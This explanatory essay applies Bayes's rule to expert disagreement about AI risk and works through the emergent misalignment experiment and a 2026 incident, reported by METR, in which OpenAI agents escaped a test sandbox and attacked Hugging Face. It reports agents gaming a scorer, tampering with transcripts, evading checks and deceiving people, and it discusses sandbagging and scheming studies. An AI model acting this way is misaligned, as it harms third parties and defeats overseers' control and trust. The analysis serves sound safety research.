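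Some experts who seem to interpret evidence differently may instead be interpreting the question differently. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI system will resist being shut down. A worried participant may picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while a sceptic pictures a trivial incident that only technically counts. They would report different reactions to a "yes", although they might react identically to the same incident. A person's prior can therefore influence what they think a question is about, and only a more detailed description of the event would separate that interpretation from the prior.

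People's answers about how they would react to future evidence are also unstable. The organisers asked about two AI incidents with large and rising numbers of deaths, first in a ten-minute question and later in an hour-long one with revised wording. If such incidents happened, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe would be 37% according to the quick answers and 17% according to the longer ones. Several concerned participants had also expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but lowered those estimates when politicians began to pay attention.

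### What the organisers thought lay deeper

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. But the concerned group put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period. The median year by which the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

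Part of the original disagreement therefore came from the date and the definition in the question. Changing only the definition reduced the disagreement much less. The medians were still 32% and 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups also had fundamentally different worldviews, beyond their views on AI. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and thought a long chain of things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned participants started from the disappearance of large mammals after humans arrived, and thought humanity would survive only if a long chain of things went right. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

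In terms of Bayes's rule, the groups differ partly in their priors, because each chose a different reference class, and partly in how they read the evidence. The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics mostly wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems first. This explanation is plausible, but the organisers drew it from what participants wrote and said. They did not measure worldviews or test whether worldviews predicted anyone's estimates. They say they do not know why people reason differently, and mention training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons.

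Goal misgeneralisation came up in the debate about whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals. One sceptic expected systems trained on human data to acquire human values. A concerned participant replied that someone can predict an animal's behaviour without thinking as the animal does, so a network might imitate people in training and behave quite differently in new situations. None of the questions for 2030 covered how common goal misgeneralisation would be, so nobody knows how much of the gap in the final estimates it accounts for.

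### Whether unfamiliarity explains doubt

A simpler explanation for scepticism is that many experts have never encountered the arguments. Field (2025) investigated this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

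Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two clusters of views. People in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a badly behaved system, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People in the second cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Despite these differences, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

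Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew the term better were less likely to say that others overstate the risks (a correlation of −0.23). The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those familiar with this term, 15% thought people could always turn a misbehaving system off, compared with 41% of the others.

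Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. But people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary. Both explanations predict the correlation that Field found, so it gives little reason to prefer either one.

The correlation is also weak, although Field describes it as strong. A value of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The ten or so safety researchers could have produced most of the correlation. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that others overstate the risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If we assume they also scored 1.8 standard deviations higher on familiarity than everyone else, these differences would produce a correlation of about −0.22 even if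 familiarity with the term made no difference within any group.

An experiment can separate the two explanations better, because participants do not choose what they learn. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but no text had a significant effect. This is weak evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause of doubt, since only 87 people reached that stage and they read for only a few minutes.

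Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had much more exposure to the arguments. They read a long series of essays on AI risk, spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and learned to summarise the case for concern. They ended with a median estimate of 0.12%, and unfamiliarity can't explain their doubts. However, they had already stayed sceptical through the tournament, so they may be unusually hard to persuade. A typical engineer who has never heard the arguments might react differently. Testing this would require randomly assigning engineers to a substantial course on AI safety and measuring their opinions months later.

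Knowing a term is also a poor measure of knowing the idea. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that advanced systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation, although most respondents barely knew the term for the argument behind it. When experts judge the statement that future systems will be "tools without their own goals or drives", they may understand "goals" differently, as they did in the Delphi study. Part of the division between the two clusters may therefore be about what the word means.

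### Mapping the disagreement

Another approach is to map the debate before asking for any numbers. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project built a computer model in which each node is a hypothesis and each link shows how one hypothesis bears on another. The model uses probabilities for the individual hypotheses to calculate the probability of various disastrous outcomes.

Normally, the builders of such a model would ask experts whether its structure is right, get a probability distribution for every node, and perhaps average the answers. The project's members decided that this would not work yet, because experts on AI safety disagree about the structure. Some disagreements are about quantities, such as the date by which superintelligent systems will exist. Others, which averaging can hide, are about how the world works, such as whether AI systems will share human aims by default.

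Two experts can agree on the probability at each node and disagree only about the link between them. Suppose two engineers each give a probability of 0.5 that the robot's training buildings were too similar and 0.5 that its reward was faulty. One thinks the faults are unrelated, so gives a probability of 0.25 that both occurred. The other thinks they usually occur together, because testing in similar buildings lets a faulty reward escape notice. This engineer gives a probability of 0.9 that the reward was faulty if the buildings were too similar, which makes the probability of both faults 0.45.

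The project's members also worried about vocabulary. Their example was the question of whether "mesa-optimisers" (systems that training turns into optimisers with aims of their own) will emerge. Researchers dispute the definition, so their answers may concern different claims. People who are not already worried about the problem probably can't give a useful answer, which biases the results towards those who are. This would also affect a survey about goal misgeneralisation that didn't explain the term.

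Their remedy was a pile sort, a method from anthropology and sociology. An expert sorts cards with terms from the field into groups, adds any missing terms, and explains the choices aloud. The interviewer asks why certain cards belong together and whether other experts would agree. An expert who puts "goal" beside "reward" probably means something different from one who puts it beside "desire". The project's members had tried this among themselves but not yet with outside experts, and the only way they had found to summarise the results was through long discussion. A pile sort can reveal that two experts think differently, but it doesn't measure how much this affects their probabilities.

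### What the interviewer should write down

An interviewer can ask what an expert means by a mechanism such as goal misgeneralisation, as a pile sort does, and also ask for the separate numbers that Bayes's rule needs. Each entry in the record should let the interviewer detect one source of disagreement.

| What to record for each expert | What a difference between experts would suggest |
|---|---|
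| The hypothesis in the expert's own words, and which borderline cases count | They are answering different questions |
| The prior, the evidence it leaves out, and the past cases or theory behind it | They have different background beliefs |
| The rival explanations the expert considered, with a prior for each | They are comparing the mechanism with different alternatives |
| The probability of each piece of evidence under the mechanism and under each rival | They read the evidence differently |
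| Which hypotheses depend on each other | They have different pictures of how the failure arose |
| Whose opinion would change the expert's mind | They trust different people |
| One future test, the chance of each result, and the expert's probability after each | They expect different results, or would draw different conclusions from them |

The interviewer should also ask for a final probability before doing any arithmetic. If the expert says 0.70 but their separate answers imply 0.34, either one of the answers is wrong or the expert is relying on something that is not in the record, and the interviewer can ask which.

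Experts should complete their records privately. The interviewer can then exchange the records and recalculate each expert's answer, substituting the other's entries one at a time. For the two engineers who ended at 0.34 and 0.33, the entry on rival explanations would matter most, because one was thinking of a damaged sensor and the other of a faulty reward. Inspecting the sensor and the reward function would do more to settle their disagreement than rereading the logs.

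## Revising the probabilities on new evidence

When the engineers inspect the robot's sensor, they will have to decide how much the result should change their probabilities. By Bayes's rule, this depends on the likelihoods, meaning how probable the result is under each hypothesis. If they estimate the likelihoods after seeing the result, they can easily choose numbers that protect the explanation they already preferred, perhaps without noticing. They can prevent this by writing down the likelihoods before the inspection.

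### What the oestrogen theories predicted

The dispute over oestrogen and endometrial cancer shows how much the revised probabilities depend on the likelihoods. The association was the same for long-term and short-term users, which neither the causal theory nor the early-detection theory had predicted.

Rothman and Greenland put no numbers on what the two theories did predict. Suppose an analyst had done so before the study, with these invented probabilities:

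| Possible result | If oestrogen causes the cancer | If it only leads to early detection |
|---|---|---|
| Risk rises with longer use | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Risk is the same for long and short use | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Risk is highest for short use | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The actual result is five times as probable under the causal theory as under the other, although it is unlikely under both. If these are the only two theories and the analyst initially thought them equally probable, the probability of the causal theory would rise from 0.50 to 0.83. It would have risen to 0.93 if risk had increased with longer use, and fallen to 0.05 if short-term users had been at the highest risk.

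After the study, a supporter of the causal theory might say that it had predicted a flat pattern all along, and could cite the drug DES as a precedent. DES causes a vaginal cancer, but the risk jumps once and does not keep rising with dose. Rothman and Greenland suggest that even the lowest dose given may have been enough for the maximum effect. If oestrogen works the same way, the supporter could give the flat pattern a probability of 0.80 under the causal theory instead of 0.25. The likelihood ratio would then be 16, and the probability of the causal theory would rise to 0.94.

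This explanation might be correct. But the probabilities in each column must sum to one, so someone who gives 0.80 to a flat pattern has at most 0.20 left for a rising one. They would have had to treat a rising risk as much weaker evidence for their theory than other supporters did. That is a real drawback of choosing 0.80 before the study, but not afterwards, when everyone knows that the risk did not rise.

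Vague hypotheses are easy to rescue in this way. As Rothman and Greenland point out, a statement like "smoking causes cardiovascular disease" has only vague consequences, and a flat pattern counts only against causal hypotheses specific enough to predict a gradient. They describe how epidemiologists can avoid this problem by using Hill's viewpoints to derive conflicting predictions from competing theories, then looking for the observation that would decide between them, instead of using the viewpoints to support a favourite theory.

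### A controlled experiment on emergent misalignment

AI researchers can often run an experiment to get the evidence that decides between possible causes, as Betley and colleagues (2025) did in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned a language model on examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

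One explanation is that the model inferred malicious intent. Someone who secretly hands over dangerous code probably wishes the user harm, so the model may have learned to behave like such a person in general. Another is that the training only damaged the model's safeguards, the habits of refusing and avoiding harm that its developers had trained into it. The third, the catch-all hypothesis, is that something else caused the harmful answers. A model could both infer intent and lose some of its safeguards, so these hypotheses are mutually exclusive only if each is defined as the cause of most of the harmful answers.

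The harmful answers alone hardly distinguish the first two explanations, because both predict them. Betley and colleagues therefore also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that stated a harmless purpose. This model did not develop the broad misbehaviour. The result counts against the explanation that insecure code wears down safeguards whatever the reason for writing it, since this model should then have misbehaved too. It fits the explanation that the first model inferred malice, because a harmless purpose removes the grounds for that inference.

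*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) is generally very critical of research on misbehaving AI systems, but it praises this work for carefully testing when the behaviour generalises. It also mentions the work as an example of researchers preregistering part of their analysis.

To see how the control should change someone's mind, suppose an analyst had written down the following likelihoods before it was run. The experimental result is real, but all the probabilities are invented.

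| Result of the control | Inferred intent | Damaged safeguards | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers nearly disappear | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| They become somewhat rarer | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| They stay about as common | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The analyst starts with priors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. With three hypotheses, one multiplies each prior by the likelihood of what happened, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities sum to one:

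$$P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(H_i)\,P(E\mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E\mid H_j)}$$

| | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred intent | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.675 |
| Damaged safeguards | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Something else | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.40 | 1 |

The analyst initially favoured damaged safeguards but now thinks inferred intent is more than five times as probable as damaged safeguards. The total of 0.40 is the probability the analyst assigned to this result before seeing it. If the harmful answers had stayed about as common, damaged safeguards would have risen to 0.82 and inferred intent would have fallen to 0.02, so the test could have either supported or weakened the analyst's initial view.

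A second analyst accepts the same likelihoods but starts with priors of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10. The products are 0.045, 0.085 and 0.04, so the posteriors are 0.26 for inferred intent, 0.50 for damaged safeguards and 0.24 for something else. This analyst still thinks damaged safeguards are the most likely cause, but is much less confident. Both analysts multiplied the odds of inferred intent relative to damaged safeguards by nine, so all their remaining disagreement comes from their priors.

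Another test with the same likelihoods would bring the second analyst's probability for inferred intent to 0.62, provided that its result is independent of the first under each hypothesis. Repeating the control on a near-identical model would not meet this condition, because if some quirk of the training examples produced the first result, it would probably produce the second one too.

More examples of emergent misalignment may not help much either. Researchers have since produced it by training models on harmful advice instead of code, which shows that insecure code is not essential. But harmful advice could both damage safeguards and suggest malicious intent, so the likelihood ratio between these two explanations is probably close to 1. A more useful test would vary the apparent intent while keeping the examples equally harmful, as the control did.

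The control also has a weakness, because it changed what the user asked for as well as the apparent intent. In the original examples, the assistant gives users something they did not want, while in the control it may be complying with the request. The model could therefore have learned to disregard what people want without forming anything like a judgement of malice. An analyst who had thought of this explanation beforehand would have given it its own row, with some probability taken from the catch-all.

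The likelihood for the catch-all is the hardest number in the calculation to defend, but the analyst can check how much it matters. Changing it from 0.4 to 0.1 would make the first analyst's probability for inferred intent 0.79, and changing it to 0.9 would make it 0.54, so inferred intent would remain the most probable cause in both cases.

Someone who favors the damaged-safeguards hypothesis might object that training damages safeguards less when the examples have an innocent purpose. Raising the likelihood from 0.10 to 0.50 for this reason would make the hypothesis's posterior probability 0.42 instead of 0.125. But adding a condition about purpose makes the hypothesis narrower, so the new version needs its own share of the prior, which should be what it would have received before anyone saw the control result.

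For example, the first analyst might have given the narrower version 0.05 of the 0.50 assigned to the damaged-safeguards hypothesis. If the narrower version made the result 90% likely, its probability would rise to about 0.11, which is nearly all the probability the hypothesis has left. A supporter can still hold the narrower version, but cannot give it the prior of the simpler one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

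Investigators of a real incident usually start work after the result is known, with no control case for comparison. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. AI agents, which are models that can act by using software, escaped this environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

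METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Nearly all ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. Fortune (2026) reports that METR produced the analysis with Redwood Research and that it came out on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

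At first, most people thought the agents had been looking for the answers to the test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* said the AI thought Hugging Face might have the answer key on its servers. OpenAI also concludes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, which it calls reward hacking.

METR instead thinks the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A Platformer journalist wrote that the investigation had corrected his belief about why the agents attacked.

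Each agent had to capture a piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it had exploited a particular flaw. Some of METR's best evidence is that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without exploiting anything. They did not use this method, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got the flag. An answer key would therefore have added little, while information about the scorer would have been valuable. Many agents had also concluded that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal.

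METR also used an AI model to label the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
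| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows are so similar that they barely favour one account over the other. METR's case depends more on the model's judgement of each agent's main motive. The model judged that about 60% of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or records of other attempts. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail, and warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent could want the records to learn about the scorer.

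If the model mislabelled one group more often than the other, its counts could put the wrong group first. Suppose 50 of the 100 agents mainly wanted solutions and 40 mainly wanted to understand the scorer. If the model put 40% of the first group in the second and made no other mistakes, it would count 30 agents in the first group and 60 in the second, which are the counts it gave. Nobody has shown that it made such mistakes. A person could check by labelling a random sample of the same agents without seeing the model's labels.

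The two accounts also agree that the agents were trying to pass a test by cheating. The difference between the accounts matters little when deciding whether reward hacking contributed to the incident, but it does matter when redesigning the scorer.

### How far written reasoning separates the hypotheses

Models like these write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and investigators can read it. In the Hugging Face case, this reasoning is fairly clear evidence that the agents had not misunderstood their instructions. In the transcripts METR checked, agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and METR found none that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent that had honestly misunderstood its instructions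 would be very unlikely to write this.

An agent's written reasoning is less helpful as evidence about a motive when the motive does not appear in it. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer, and the models often switched to that answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent with a certain motive writes about it 25% of the time, while an agent without it appears to do so 2% of the time. Finding the motive in a transcript then has a likelihood ratio of 12.5. Not finding it has a ratio of 0.75/0.98, or about 0.77, which would lower a probability of 0.50 only to 0.43.

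An agent's failure to mention a motive is stronger evidence against that motive when it recurs across many transcripts than when it occurs in one. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, although the agents frequently reasoned about evading automated checks. If a tenth of the agents had wanted to hide from people and a quarter of those had written about it, we would expect about 32 transcripts to mention it. But treating the lack of such mentions as strong evidence assumes that the agents' silences were independent. If training had taught the model never to write about such a motive, all 1,300 transcripts could lack any mention of it for that same reason.

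OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, which makes such a shared silence less likely. The agents also showed little sign of trying to manipulate their reasoning, even when they tampered with other parts of their transcripts. METR found successful tampering in about 7% of the transcripts. All of it appeared to be small in scale, but METR could not rule out having missed more sophisticated cases.

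METR could not read so many long transcripts in six days, so it delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR did not notice the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. The model's summaries are therefore weaker evidence than the quotations they contain.

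An agent's written reasoning sometimes explains behaviour that would otherwise seem to count heavily against a hypothesis. Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but could inform the others. This would be surprising if every agent cared only about its own score. However, one volunteer wrote that its own prospects were perhaps already close to zero, so the sacrifice was rational. Another agent removed a risky script shortly before submitting its work because it judged the danger to its own result too great. The sacrifices are therefore weaker evidence of concern for other agents than they first appear, although some agents did describe their actions as altruistic.

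### What in training produced the behaviour

An agent's reasoning during the attack can suggest what it was trying to do, but it is weak evidence of how training produced that tendency. Tunguz (2026), an investor, argues in a blog post that specification gaming (another name for reward hacking), instrumental goals and goal misgeneralisation all fit the facts. If they fit equally well, the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, and everyone should keep their prior odds. Tunguz adds that companies' next step should be to improve their controls, whichever label applies. This is reasonable advice for people who run the systems, but developers who train the next model need to know the cause to decide whether to correct the rewards or vary the training situations.

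Training records can help distinguish a faulty reward from goal misgeneralisation, which can occur without the unwanted behaviour ever having earned high marks in training. OpenAI found agents in its records that had earned rewards by cheating. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward. Another agent gave itself full control of its machine to change the time on a social media post, and was also rewarded. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

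These findings fit reward misspecification better than goal misgeneralisation as Shah and colleagues define it. But OpenAI says that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier models, so investigators would probably have found rewarded cheating in the training records even if it had not contributed to this incident. Suppose, using invented figures, that the probability of finding it was 0.95 if it contributed and 0.70 if it did not. The likelihood ratio would then be only about 1.4. Comparing models whose training rewarded different amounts of cheating would provide stronger evidence.

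The message board seems to have had a more mixed origin. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. Training then sometimes rewarded them for using these channels. Poor generalisation and faulty rewards could therefore both be component causes of the behaviour.

METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training because this was outside the agreed scope. The account of the rewards therefore comes only from OpenAI. METR has called for independent investigations of root causes after such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would check whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

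OpenAI also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved. This suggests that impossible tasks contributed to the misbehaviour, but it is only a correlation. Agents may have worked longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board.

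The closest thing to a control is a test OpenAI built after the incident to measure how often a model attacks off-limits infrastructure during these exercises. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. If the two conditions were otherwise comparable, Dawid and colleagues' lower limit implies that at least 99% of the attacks in the research setting would not have happened in the customer setting. This is much stronger evidence about the effect of the setting than any number of quotations from the transcripts. However, the comparison changed the instructions and the software together, so it does not separate their effects, and it does not show what the agents were trying to achieve when they did attack.

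METR's transcripts cannot provide a control for the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR's main set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. To know how much the board contributed, investigators would also need to see what similar agents did without it.

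### What a striking anecdote can support

*Lessons from a Chimp*, published a year before the break-in, argues that research on scheming relied too heavily on striking stories. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and many researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. They had no estimate of how often she would produce a fitting combination by chance.

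The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could use language. He recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs. In Nim's longest "sentence", which was 16 signs long, he repeatedly asked for an orange. The duller hypothesis, that apes sign more or less at random until they get a treat, explained the results at least as well as the hypothesis that Nim was using language.

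A memorable example can be almost worthless as evidence when researchers search many runs to find it. Suppose a model has no tendency to scheme, but accidentally produces something that looks like scheming in one run out of 1,000. Researchers who search 5,000 runs have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one example. If the model did have such a tendency and showed it in one run out of 100, they would be practically certain to find one. The likelihood ratio for "we found an example" is therefore about 1.01.

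Counting the examples is much more informative. The researchers should expect about 5 among 5,000 runs in the first case and about 50 in the second, so a count of 48 would be decisive evidence for the second. This is why Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurred and under what conditions, as well as the most impressive transcript.

Some evidence seems stronger than it is. In a well-known story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test designed to keep out bots. People who retell it often omit that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web on the model's behalf. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much help the model received.

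In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the position in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, although such moves could also just be bad ones.

In other studies, the control does not rule out the obvious alternative explanation. Researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did so more often than a model told to answer correctly. This may show that models can hide their abilities, but one would expect the same result from any model that follows instructions. Similarly, when a model is told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, its wavering may seem to show a wish to survive. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions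 about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, its wavering over shutdown is not evidence of such a wish.

The tight-knit community that does this research could make the problem worse. Most of its members are worried about advanced AI, and Summerfield and colleagues warn that they may therefore over-interpret ambiguous behaviour. A researcher with a high prior may give a transcript too high a likelihood ratio, and so count the prior twice. People with different priors could help prevent this by agreeing on the likelihoods beforehand, as in an adversarial collaboration.

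Summerfield and colleagues also discuss the objection that anecdotes are a reasonable way to study worst cases. They accept that anecdotes can reveal risks, but argue that only replication can distinguish a tendency from an accident. A tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and people can only tell by watching more serves. The objection is strongest for claims about ability, because a single well-documented success is enough to show that a model can do something. The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents could carry out an attack of this kind, but not how often they would try.

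Another objection is that the consequences could be so serious that people should accept any evidence of scheming. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the importance of an outcome should not affect how people assess the evidence. They are right about the probability, but the importance of an outcome should affect how people act. If a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $100, it is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is above 1%. Someone who believes that scheming is improbable can therefore support the precaution without exaggerating the evidence.

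Summerfield and colleagues concede that their comparison with apes is imperfect because AI models, unlike apes, become more intelligent every few months. A study that waits for every possible control could be obsolete before it appears, but they still think researchers had favoured speed too much. Some people say that models openly describe their schemes in their written reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues consider this suggestive, but warn that the text may only partly reflect what determines a model's answer.

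Some of these criticisms do not apply to the Hugging Face incident. It was not a role-playing exercise, nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the damage was real. METR also counted behaviours across many transcripts rather than relying on a few quotations. But the complaint about controls still applies because there were no comparison groups, and METR cautions that an AI model selected its anecdotes. The incident is strong evidence that agents will sometimes knowingly break rules to pass a test. The evidence that these agents were scheming, which is a separate hypothesis, is much weaker.

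### Planning a change of mind

Two people who start from the same probability of scheming could revise it differently after the incident. With a prior of 0.25, someone who thinks the incident was 1.2 times as probable if models scheme than if they don't would move to 0.29. Someone who thinks it was three times as probable would move to 0.50. If neither stated a likelihood beforehand, nobody can tell whether their ratios reflect the views they already held or how the news made them feel.

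*How will we update about scheming?* (Greenblatt, 2025), subtitled "A quantitative description of how I expect to change my mind," is an example of planning ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated a probability of about 25% that the first AI systems capable of making top human experts obsolete would be scheming. He thought it was also very important to know how far future evidence would resolve this uncertainty.

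Two researchers who both assign 25% can expect to learn very different amounts from new evidence. Suppose one expects to still be at 25% when those systems arrive, because no available test would distinguish a schemer from an honest system. The other expects good tests, and thinks there is a 75% chance of ending at 5% and a 25% chance of ending at 85%, which also averages to 25% (0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.25). The first has to decide on precautions using the current estimate, while the second may have good reason to pay for the tests and postpone expensive decisions until the results are in.

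A public plan also lets other people check whether someone followed it. For example, a researcher might start at a 25% probability of scheming and give a 20% chance to a certain finding, such as a model secretly sabotaging its work in a controlled test. If the researcher promises to move to 55% if it happens, they must move to 17.5% if it doesn't. If the finding occurs and they move only to 30%, colleagues can ask what changed. If the date passes without the finding and they stay at 25%, they have ignored evidence they had said would count against scheming.

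Greenblatt was later one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices. Readers of that investigation can look up what he thought about scheming 19 months earlier and take it into account, which they can't do for an investigator who never published a figure.

Organisers cannot list every event in advance, but when something unexpected happens, they can still ask for likelihoods from people who have not yet seen the details. For example, before METR's report came out, they could have described the labelling exercise to a panel and asked how many of the 100 agents would show an interest in the scorer if they mainly wanted solutions. A panellist who answered "about 90" would have had to treat the actual count of 97 as weak evidence against that motive, while one who answered "about 20" would have had to treat it as strong evidence.

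## Testing the experts and combining their answers

Writing down likelihoods in advance stops experts from adjusting them later, but it doesn't make them accurate. Organisers can test accuracy with seed questions. The experts don't know the answers to these, but the organisers do or soon will. The organisers mainly check calibration, which is how closely an expert's stated probabilities match how often the hypotheses turn out to be true. If an expert gives each of 100 hypotheses a probability of 0.30, about 30 should be true.

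A well-calibrated expert may still be of little help. Suppose that 30 of 100 hypotheses are true. An expert who knows only this overall rate can give 0.30 to every hypothesis and be perfectly calibrated. A second expert gives 0.90 to 20 hypotheses, of which 18 are true, and 0.15 to the other 80, of which 12 are true. This expert is just as well calibrated, but can also tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones. The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better, and the first expert scores 0.21 and the second 0.12.

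### Cooke's method

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the best-known way of turning such tests into weights. In *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, he first asks experts for three values for each seed quantity, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. An expert might answer 20, 60 and 90 for the percentage of parcels that a retrained robot will shelve.

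The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. Write pᵢ for these expected shares, sᵢ for the shares that actually occur, and N for the number of seed questions. Cooke measures the mismatch by

$$r = 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

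The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that someone with perfect calibration would have a mismatch of at least r by chance. With enough questions, the analyst can read it from a chi-square table with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means the answers fell about where the expert said they would, and a score near 0 means the stated probabilities are very hard to believe.

Cooke's other score, informativeness, measures how narrowly the expert concentrates probability. The analyst picks a range wide enough for everyone's answers and compares the expert with someone who spreads probability evenly over it. If rᵢ is the fraction of that range covered by interval i, the score for one question is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ). On a range from 0 to 100, the answers 20, 60 and 90 score 0.13, while 50, 60 and 65 score 1.45. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the distance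 between the outer two answers.

The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off. Here are three invented experts who answered ten seed questions, with a cut-off of 0.05:

| | First expert | Second expert | Third expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% value | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 5 | 4 | 2 |
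| Above the 95% value | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Average informativeness | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Product | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Final weight | 54% | 46% | 0 |

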